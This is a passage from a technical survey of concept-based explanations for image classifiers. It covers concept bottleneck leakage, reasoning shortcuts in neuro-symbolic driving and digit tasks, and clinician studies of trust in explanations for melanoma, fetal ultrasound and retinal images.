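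| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor hid every failure. When the true rule was applied to Grounding DINO's labels, it was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 2.8 percent of the time. Grounding DINO got 85 percent of the concepts right, but a detector that rarely fires is usually right, because most concepts are absent from most pictures.

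The first row shows that a bottleneck can have accurate concepts, though a separate measure indicated that its trained label predictor still used leakage. The test can also be too strict. If the scores for "red" rank the pictures correctly but all fall below the cut-off, the true rule treats every object as not red, while a trained label predictor can adjust to the shift.

### Five concepts per decision

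Srivastava and colleagues proposed limiting how many concepts each class can use. Their number of effective concepts is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) cites a post-hoc bottleneck with about 500 non-zero weights for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, which gives an NEC of about 50. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because people can easily check five concepts.

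They also built a new bottleneck, VLG-CBM, whose concepts have to be visible in the training pictures. A language model lists phrases for each class, and Grounding DINO tries to draw a box around whatever each phrase describes. Phrases that it never finds are dropped, which should remove ones like "loud music", a concept that had appeared in a label-free bottleneck. These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5:

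| Pictures and network | Random concepts available | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 1,024 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 1,024 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 4,096 | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 512 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4,096 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 512 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

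A low NEC usually makes random concepts classify clearly worse than chosen ones, but in the last row random concepts beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 percentage points. The ResNet-18 in that row had already learned to recognise the bird species, so its activations were organised by species before anyone added concepts. Each species could also use its own selection from the 512 random directions, and there are almost 290 billion ways to choose five.

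Showing users only the five most important concepts of a larger model is not a substitute for training the model to use few concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49 percent of the label-free bottleneck's decisions changed, as did 81 percent of LaBo's. For one bird, LaBo's top five concepts contributed 0.02 each to the logit, and the rest contributed 41.25 together. Only 0.12 percent of decisions changed for VLG-CBM, which they trained with an NEC of 5.

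### When the class supplies the concept

VLG-CBM has a weakness that limiting the number of concepts can't fix. For a training picture labelled "crow", Grounding DINO searches only for the phrases written for crows. If a phrase belongs to crows alone, all its positive examples are crows, and the concept predictor can learn to detect crows regardless of what the phrase describes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) demonstrated this by replacing every concept name with meaningless text while keeping each concept assigned to the same classes. VLG-CBM still classified example pictures correctly using only one or two concepts.

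The majority-vote labels for birds had a similar fault, since the species also determined the concepts. One remedy is to search every picture for every phrase, regardless of class, and the same paper describes a version of VLG-CBM that does this.

Other recent designs also try to make do with fewer concepts or give random ones less room:

- *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a hierarchy instead of one long list. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, it reached only 75 percent, less than a flat bottleneck with the same number. But guessing would give 10 percent, so the random concepts still let through a good deal of information.
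- Bénard and colleagues argue that weighted sums themselves attract irrelevant concepts. If a logit doesn't rise in a straight line with a concept's score, the model gives weight to related concepts to make up the difference. Their method fits a curve for each concept and drops those that hardly affect the logit.
- *AnyBottle* (2026) matches the accuracy of an ordinary network on most of six collections with far fewer concepts than earlier methods, which makes its list easier to inspect.

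### Machines as annotators

All these methods rely on a machine to decide which concepts a picture contains. Debole and colleagues compared such decisions with human annotations. They measured precision, the share of a model's positive labels that people agreed with, and recall, the share of people's positive labels that the model found. They averaged both over the concepts:

| Annotator | Artificial 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
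|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The first number in each cell is precision and the second is recall. Quality varied so much between collections that success on birds is weak evidence of success on faces. Even for birds, the figures depend on the evaluation. Srivastava and colleagues reported a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97 for Grounding DINO. The models' training pictures must have included plenty of colours and simple shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial shapes look too unlike those pictures. They did not test the larger models available at the time, so these results describe commonly used annotators rather than the best that machines could do.

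They then trained bottlenecks on the same concept lists, with labels from either people or machines. On the artificial shapes, where the task was to detect a red pill, a label-free bottleneck scored 0.96 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. On the concepts themselves, they scored 0.31 and 0.99. On birds, the label-free bottleneck scored 0.68 at naming the species and the human-labelled one scored 0.69, but on the concepts they scored 0.25 and 0.91.

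The concept score is meant to be the area under a curve, where guessing gives 0.5. Values near 0.3 would mean that the detectors systematically get the concepts backwards, which seems unlikely. The low values may partly reflect how the researchers computed the score. The large gap between human and machine labels is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

### Where the concept labels go wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for ways to predict such failures. One cause is domain shift, where the pictures used to learn a concept look different from those in the task. A direction for "striped" learned from abstract patterns may not detect stripes on small objects.

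To estimate the shift, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is

divergence ≈ 2 × (1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0. One that errs 10 percent of the time gives 1.6, and a perfect one gives 2. According to an established theorem, a concept's error on the task is at most its error on the original pictures plus half the divergence, plus terms that the researchers treat as constant or negligible. At a divergence of 1.6, the bound allows an extra error of 0.8, so it guarantees very little. The divergence works better as a warning sign. On Elements, it had a correlation above 0.9 with how much the concept predictors' error actually changed between the sets of pictures. Its main practical advantage is that it requires no concept labels for the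 task.

Labelling the task's own pictures by machine avoids domain shift but can introduce systematic errors. The concept predictor still learns the right concept if the errors are unrelated to the network's activations:

average of (machine label − true label) × activation = 0

Suppose an activation is 1 in two pictures of water and 0 in two pictures of land. If a machine wrongly labels both water pictures "boat", the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the concept shifts towards water. If it wrongly labels one water picture "boat" and misses a real boat in the other, the average is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, and the errors cancel. This explains why flipping a quarter of the labels at random did so little damage in the earlier table.

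On both Elements and the birds, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were clearly related to the activations. But the strength of this relation is a poor way to choose between annotators. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion because it had the lowest average correlation on Elements (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but the true rule failed almost completely with the concepts learned from Grounding DINO's labels. The size of the errors also matters, and measuring either their size or their relation to the activations requires some true labels.

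### Making nonsense concepts fail

Tapli and colleagues would rather reject bad concept lists before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities p and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

H reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 concepts match equally well. It is lower when a few concepts stand out, as they should if the list suits the pictures. On the 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts scored 3.66, the Roman law concepts 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the birds, the human-annotated attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman law concepts 4.49. The annotated attributes scored lower, as expected, but the gap is so small that it would be hard to judge a single list of bird concepts without a nonsense list for comparison.

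Tapli and colleagues also changed the network so that its accuracy depends more on the concepts. In many recent bottlenecks, the concept predictor and the label predictor each multiply by a single table of weights, so random directions can reproduce the original logit. They gave the concept predictor two layers and set negative values between them to zero. Nonsense concepts then lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes by about 25 percentage points, but hardly affected the accuracy of the purely linear version.

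The change helps, but it doesn't force the decision to depend on the concepts, as Tapli and colleagues suggest. With A₁ and A₂ as the concept predictor's two tables and B as the label predictor's, the network computes

B A₂ max(0, A₁ a)

Tables B and A₂ still come one after the other, so the label predictor may be able to recover much of what the hidden layer contains, whatever the concepts mean. The results fit this reading. The network was right 85.5 percent of the time with relevant concepts, so it must still have been right about 60 percent of the time with nonsense concepts. Guessing among 100 classes would be right 1 percent of the time.

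Another addition, training the label predictor to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck, raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 percent on the ImageNet classes and from 33.6 to 35.4 percent on a collection of scenes. But the imitated classifier doesn't use the concepts, so copying it could encourage leakage. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check these models for leakage.

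## Driving decisions: correct rules applied to wrong concepts

Replacing a trained label predictor with the true rule exposed faulty concepts, because those concepts had never had to fit the rule. Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, include the rule from the start. A network detects concepts, and a human-written rule turns them into a decision. The decision therefore follows from the detected concepts, whereas the reasoning engine that Doran and colleagues proposed would have produced an argument alongside the network's output. However, the network usually learns the concepts only from the correct decisions, without concept labels, so it can learn wrong concepts that happen to fit the rule.

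Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe several such systems. One of them, DeepProbLog, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a decision. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The car may go only if neither is present, so

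P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Training adjusts the detectors to make the correct decision more probable. For example, a barely trained network might output 0.6 for "red light" and 0.3 for "pedestrian" on a photograph of a pedestrian with no traffic light in view. The probability of stopping is then 0.72. Raising "pedestrian" by 0.1 would increase it to 0.76, but raising "red light" by 0.1 would increase it to 0.79, so training strengthens the "red light" detector more, even though there is no red light.

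### Mistaking pedestrians for red lights

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use this driving rule to show how a network can confuse the two concepts without making a single wrong decision. They then imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The table shows what happens if the network swaps the concepts completely:

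| In the picture | Network's output | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, true concepts | Emergency rule, network's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go | go | go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | Both | stop | stop | stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the true and swapped concepts lead to the same decision in every row, so the training labels can't distinguish them. Under the emergency rule, the swapped concepts make the ambulance wait at red lights and drive towards pedestrians.

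The explanation is wrong even before anyone changes the rule. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation reads "stop, because of a red light". The deduction is valid, and the decision depends on the detected feature and no other. But the feature has the wrong name, and a reasoning engine can't detect this because it takes the detected concepts as its premises and never compares them with the picture. Even a formal proof that the ambulance always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian" would not prevent it from driving towards real pedestrians.

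### When labels leave the concepts open

This failure is called a reasoning shortcut, a term from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). Marconato and colleagues define it as a set of concept predictions that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. To count the shortcuts in a task, let α map each combination of true concepts g to the combination the network outputs, and let β be the rule. A mapping fits the labels if

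β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit, minus one for the intended mapping.

In the driving example, "neither" must map to itself, because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three combinations can map to any of those three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One of these shortcuts outputs both concepts whenever the car should stop. Collecting more photographs would not rule out any shortcuts, since the count already assumes that every combination appears in training. If the rule gave each combination its own label, there would be no shortcuts.

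Missing combinations create further shortcuts. In a small example from the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, a network must add two handwritten digits after training on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose it reads each digit separately and always reads the same digit the same way. Ten pairs of readings for 4 and 5 add up to 9, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0, and six pairs for 3 and 2 add up to 5. Of the 10 × 6 = 60 mappings that fit the training sums, 59 are shortcuts. One shortcut reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

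Two more training examples remove all 59 shortcuts. The first adds two 5s to make 10, so the network must read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. The second adds a 5 and a 3 to make 8, so it must also read 3 correctly, and therefore 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes such shortcuts to symmetries. The two original sums have no digit in common, so the readings in one can change without affecting the other. Connecting the sums isn't always enough, because some rules, such as those of modular arithmetic, still allow all the values to shift together.

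Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove that labels are sufficient to recover the intended concepts under four conditions:

- Each picture determines its concepts.
- Each combination of concepts determines one label.
- No unintended mapping fits the training labels.
- Spreading probability over combinations with different labels never makes a label more probable than the best single combination would.

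Under these conditions, any network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. Street scenes are unlikely to meet all of them. A parked van can hide a pedestrian, which violates the first condition, and the driving rule violates the third.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes countrss, a program that can count the mappings before anyone trains a network. For three yes-or-no concepts and training data with every combination, it found 6 mappings for the rule "all three are present" and 24 for "an odd number are present". The 6 are the possible orders of the three concepts, including the intended one. With a single training example, the odd-number rule allowed 192.

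### Digit sums and driving photographs

To test whether networks learn the available shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on digit sums. When the training data included all 100 pairs of digits and the network processed both digits together, 83 to 100 percent of the runs that fitted the labels well learned a shortcut, depending on the system. When the network processed each digit separately, none did.

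Processing the digits separately was not enough to identify them correctly when most pairs were missing. In a version with only 16 pairs, each containing two even or two odd digits, a network could exchange even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. The three systems had F1 scores between 85 and 99 percent on the sums but below 1 percent on the digits.

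They also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam photographs with 21 annotated concepts and four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left. These are the F1 scores on new photographs:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With a reward for varied concept predictions | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
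| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but slightly lowered the action score, so someone choosing a system by its driving decisions would pick one with worse concepts. The concept score of 39.4 percent without these labels probably overstates the effect of shortcuts. Even with concept labels, the score was only about 60 percent, and many of the annotations needed for left turns were wrong. Strictly speaking, a shortcut must also fit the action labels as well as possible, but the action score was 71 percent, so some of the concept errors may be ordinary mistakes.

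The errors were often cruder than swapping one concept for another. For some actions, the network output the same combination of concepts for every photograph, regardless of what was on the road.

To test the emergency rule, Bortolotti and colleagues generated artificial traffic scenes. DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 0.80 under the ordinary rules to 0.62 under the emergency rules, and its concept score was 0.49. Wrong concepts may not explain the whole drop, because a classifier based on CLIP had both the lowest concept score of the five systems tested (0.43) and the smallest drop (from 0.90 to 0.81). This comparison is rough, since the CLIP classifier's concept score came from TCAV, which can add errors.

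### When the network also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model learns its rule from data. Without concept labels, learning the rule allows many more shortcuts than fixing it in advance. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

Suppose the training set contains even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs of digits, but no even-odd pairs. A network can map each digit to 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all three kinds of pair. For an even-odd pair, it gives −1 instead of 1. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than the intended ones, which makes them easy to learn.

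In the experiment, a bottleneck model had an F1 score of 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Training with labels for every concept raised the even-odd score only to 0.40, and also training the rule on the true concepts raised it to 0.97. Correct concept labels are therefore not enough if the network can still learn the wrong rule.

### Ways to rule out shortcuts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but labelling every combination takes a lot of work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs only a few labelled examples per concept. It averages the activations of each concept's examples and assigns a new picture to the concept with the nearest average. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) similarly uses one labelled image per digit to choose between readings of the digits that fit the sums equally well. This approach relies on pictures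 of the same concept having similar activations, which is more plausible for digits than for obstacles on a road. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, neither full concept labels nor a few labels per concept have removed every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks at once. If each driving photograph came with both the ordinary and the emergency decision, only 4 of the 27 mappings would still fit. The network could still get the light wrong when a pedestrian was present, but it would have to detect the pedestrian. In a digit experiment by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 percent when it learned only sums, 38 percent when it learned only products, and 99.8 percent when it learned both.

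Adding products to the example with two sums still leaves four of the 60 mappings, because exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 2 and 3. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state that only the intended mapping remains. A third task, deciding which digit is larger, would rule out the other three.

Researchers can also require the network to redraw the picture from its concepts, which prevents it from giving two different digits the same reading. In the example with two sums, redrawing alone would still leave 36 mappings. It also wouldn't prevent the driving swap, because a network can learn to draw a pedestrian from a feature named "red light". With the 16 pairs of even or odd digits, redrawing alone didn't improve the concepts of any of the three systems. DeepProbLog reached a concept score of 96 percent only when the researchers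 combined redrawing with some concept labels and a reward for varied predictions.

### Reporting that the concepts are uncertain

If no remedy is available, the network can still indicate which concepts the labels don't determine. BEARS trains several concept detectors that all fit the labels, but encourages them to disagree. If half of them learn the intended concepts and half swap "pedestrian" and "red light", their average for a photograph of a pedestrian is 0.5 for each, while they still agree about green lights. The explanation could then read "stop, because of a pedestrian or a red light", which is as much as the labels support. Annotators can also use the disagreement to decide which concepts to label first.

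A single network often can't express this uncertainty, because many systems treat the concepts as independent. With both probabilities at 0.5, such a system would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to "neither", and therefore to going, although every detector leads to the decision to stop. Training penalises this error, so the system settles on one of the two concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a system should divide its probability equally among the combinations that the data can't tell apart. BEARS can do this because it averages over whole networks, typically 5 to 10, but it therefore takes more computation. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others.

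### Specifying the reasoning in advance

Some recent work gives designers more control over how a system reasons. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in one matrix. They report that how a system connects logic to its neural network strongly affects how well it avoids shortcuts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes CREAM, a bottleneck model that uses a graph instead of strict logical rules. The designer specifies which concepts may influence which other concepts and classes, and the model removes all other connections. For pictures of clothing, "clothes" can influence "tops", and "tops" can influence "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". A user who sees a wrong label has only a few concepts to check, and correcting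 "clothes" can also update "tops". Knowing that an item is a top isn't enough to tell a T-shirt from a pullover, so an optional side channel can supply the missing information. A penalty encourages the model to rely on the concepts instead of this channel.

Kalampalikis and colleagues argue that the graph also limits leakage, because irrelevant concepts can't affect a class. But a graph in which "pedestrian" and "red light" both influence "stop" fits the swapped driving network as well as the intended one. CREAM's concept labels protect against such a swap, and the graph can't replace them.

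## Skin lesions: what people conclude from concept explanations

If a self-driving car stops and the explanation given is a red light, a passenger who sees only a pedestrian can tell that something is wrong. Concept explanations allow this kind of check, but a person has to do the checking. A doctor who reads "melanoma, because of grey patterns and white lines" has to find both features in the image, judge whether they justify the diagnosis, and decide how much to rely on a system that may be wrong.

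An explanation can affect a doctor's trust in the system, her own diagnosis, and her understanding of the system's decision, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the system chose "melanoma" because of a ruler next to the lesion, but the explanation mentions white lines. The doctor may trust the system more because the explanation sounds like a colleague's, and her own diagnosis may improve because she notices white lines she had missed. But she would still be wrong about the system's reason. An explanation that revealed the ruler would correct her and would probably lower her trust.

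### A diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanomas from benign moles in magnified photographs of the skin. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 pictures with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They worked from a fixed list of characteristics, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, choosing those that supported each diagnosis and outlining them in the picture.

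A ResNet-50 learned to predict these characteristics, and the system diagnoses a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. Doctors can follow this last step without any calculation. Training also penalised the network when its heat map for a characteristic differed from the dermatologists' outline:

loss = error on the characteristics + 10 × mismatch between heat maps and outlines

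The explanation lists the characteristics in words, grades the evidence for them as strong or weak, and marks the most influential region with a line.

The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81 percent, compared with 80 percent for an ordinary network. Its heat maps were 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4 times for the ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues take this to suggest that the system relies less on rulers and skin markings. However, training rewarded heat maps that stayed within the outlines, which weakens this evidence.

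The dermatologists knew the diagnosis when they chose the characteristics, so a network could learn to recognise the diagnosis first and then list the characteristics that usually accompany it, as with the majority-vote lists for birds. One characteristic, "melanoma simulator", already depends on the diagnosis, since it describes a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator chose it for most of the moles, and it became the system's most common explanation for them.

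### More confident, but hardly more accurate

In the reader study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same 15 pictures three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and explanation in the third:

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
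| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis clearly made the clinicians more accurate. The explanation added only 0.9 percentage points to their accuracy, which could easily be chance. But compared with the second round, it raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the system by 18 percent.

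More trust is useful if it goes to the right cases, but the clinicians trusted the system about equally whether it reported strong evidence (6.95 out of 10 on average) or not (6.96). With explanations, they also agreed with more of its wrong diagnoses, although the 95 percent confidence interval for this increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points, so the study can't show whether the explanations had this effect.

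Some of the extra confidence may reflect practice, because the explanations always came in the last round. A comparison group that saw the pictures three times without explanations would have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. One of the seven measured trust by radiologists' confidence in the labels, but a person can be confident in a label without trusting the system that produced it.

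### A small gain in accuracy

A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find better decisions. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 pictures, first with the system's diagnosis alone and at least two weeks later with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, a statistically significant increase that amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse, and 22 stayed the same.

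The researchers suggest that this result may differ from the earlier one because the new system was more accurate, the dermatologists didn't have to rate their trust and confidence, and they saw only the characteristic that the system was most certain of. But the dermatologists again saw the explanations last, by which time they could have recognised the pictures or become better at the task. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, which makes recognition less likely but doesn't rule out improvement.

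The new system also predicts the diagnosis separately from the characteristics, which let it learn from pictures without annotations. The diagnosis no longer follows from a count of characteristics, so the system could diagnose a melanoma based on features that none of them describes. Dermatologists therefore made better decisions in the study whose explanations were a poorer guide to how the system reached its diagnosis. A separate program that pointed out suspicious characteristics, but played no part in the diagnosis, might help a dermatologist just as much.

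The eye-tracking data show that dermatologists made more effort when they disagreed with the system. With explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the figures were 19.6 and 14.2. Looking harder at disagreements is sensible, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the system make the same mistake.

### Explanations that sonographers found confusing

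In the Oxford study *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound pictures of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them had training in judging age by eye. The model compared parts of each picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. Its "this looks like that" explanations showed these matches with heat maps. Prototypes have no names, so readers have to work out for themselves what the matching parts have in common.

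The average error was 23.5 days when the clinicians worked alone, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with its explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Six clinicians improved with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, but four got worse, by up to 4.6 days.

The researchers also measured whether the clinicians relied on the model at the right times. Suppose a fetus is 25 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 30 weeks, and the model estimates 26. The model is closer, so she should move towards its estimate. If her first estimate had been 25 weeks, she should have kept it. The clinicians made the appropriate choice in 65.8 percent of cases without explanations and 69.2 percent with them, a difference that could again be due to chance.

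On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant. Nicolson (2024) concluded in his thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match the way users make decisions. The later article presents the mismatch only as a hypothesis, and a study with ten participants can't support a stronger claim.

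Their comments make the hypothesis plausible. One participant complained that the model sometimes analysed the back of the skull and sometimes the frontal bone, in parts of the picture too unclear to judge by eye. Another lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them, and her average error grew by 4.4 days. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so anyone who rejected its estimates because of a confusing explanation gave up good advice.

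Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error. There were exceptions, such as the participant whose error grew the most, who wrote that it had been interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion.

### Should an explanation match the reader's reasoning?

The melanoma study of 2024 offers another test of the mismatch hypothesis. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics that each clinician had chosen when working alone with those the system listed:

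overlap = 2 × shared characteristics / (clinician's characteristics + system's characteristics)

If the clinician and the system each list two characteristics and share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. When both diagnosed a melanoma, clinicians trusted the system slightly more if the overlap was greater, with a correlation of 0.23. For moles, the correlation was −0.10, perhaps because many clinicians disagreed with "melanoma simulator". Overlap with the clinician's reasoning therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences in trust.

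It is also unclear whose reasoning an explanation should match. The average overlap in explanations was 0.27 between a clinician and the system and 0.28 between two clinicians. This mainly shows that the system's explanations differed from clinicians' about as much as clinicians' explanations differed from one another, though Chanda and colleagues describe it as strong alignment.

A close match can mislead because it makes an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. Distrust can be a sign of understanding. A sonographer who sees the model match the back of one skull with the front of another has learned something true about the model. She is wrong only if she concludes that the model's estimates must be worse than hers.

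### Testing concepts one at a time

A doctor can see whether a photograph contains blood vessels, but not whether the network's "blood vessels" score depends on them. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) test this dependence separately for each concept. They examined 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They used two systems, MedSAM, which outlines the concepts in the picture, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about them.

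ConceptSMILE divides a photograph into about seven regions, blacks out 50 different combinations of them, and records how much each concept's score changes. Its measure of faithfulness is the correlation between how strongly the masking affects a concept's region and how much the score changes. For example, if hiding 0, 20 and 60 percent of the vessels lowered the vessel score by 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation would be 1. These are the lowest and highest averages among the four collections:

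| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

A user should therefore trust Qwen2.5-VL more on blood vessels than on the optic disc, a difference that a single score for the whole system would not show. In another test, the researchers added a hospital logo to the photographs. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc hardly changed in three of the four collections, but those for blood vessels changed considerably in all four.

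The audit is coarse because blacking out one of seven regions can hide several structures at once. Neither system made a diagnosis, so the scores help show whether the concepts match their names, but not whether a diagnosis depends on them. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove causation and that no clinicians took part.

### How many concepts people can use

Leaving out the concepts that fail such an audit would also make explanations shorter. Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied how people cope with long explanations. In one of their examples, a simple formula uses 37 concepts to explain a network's answer "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, a sofa subtracts 1.3, and so on down to a flower, which subtracts 0.1. To use the formula, a reader must check which of the 37 concepts are in the photograph.

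In an experiment with 125 people recruited online, participants recognised an average of 71.7 percent of the concepts in a picture when the explanation had 8 concepts, and 56.8 percent when it had 32. If a picture contains five of the listed concepts and people overlook each one independently, their chance of finding all five is 19 percent with 8 concepts and 6 percent with 32. Missing the bed changes the bedroom score by 4.2, compared with 0.5 for missing a plate.

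Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend this as an upper limit. But that limit reflects people's stated preferences, and at 32 concepts they were already overlooking more than two in five. Srivastava and colleagues' recommendation of about five concepts per class looks more realistic for anyone who has to check every concept.

The participants also tried to predict the network's output, and were right 64.8 percent of the time with explanations of 8 concepts and 60.0 percent with example pictures. Individual scores varied widely (the standard deviations were 24 and 30 percentage points), so the researchers see little or no advantage for concepts. Other tests have gone better, such as one where CRAFT helped people predict whether a network would classify an image as "husky" or "wolf".

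Asking people to predict a network's output is a more demanding test of an explanation than asking whether they like it, but a correct prediction doesn't show that they learned the reason for the output. If the network is usually right, a person can predict "bedroom" by recognising the bedroom herself.

### Learning the real reason

Researchers can test whether readers learn why a network produced a label only if they know the reason themselves. Nicolson describes a competition whose organisers had tampered with a network so that certain triggers led to wrong labels. For example, the network tended to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada". His method, TextCAVs, uses CLIP to turn words into concept directions. For each affected class, it lists the five concepts whose influence grew the most compared with an untampered network.

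One hundred people recruited online saw only these five concepts and had to choose the trigger from eight options. They were right 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Accuracy for individual triggers ranged from 8 to 74 percent. Some wrong answers weren't the participants' fault, because some lists of concepts had no apparent connection with the trigger.

The studies measured quite different things:

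| Study | Trust or preference | Quality of decisions | Knowledge of the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | Trust rose | No clear change | Not tested |
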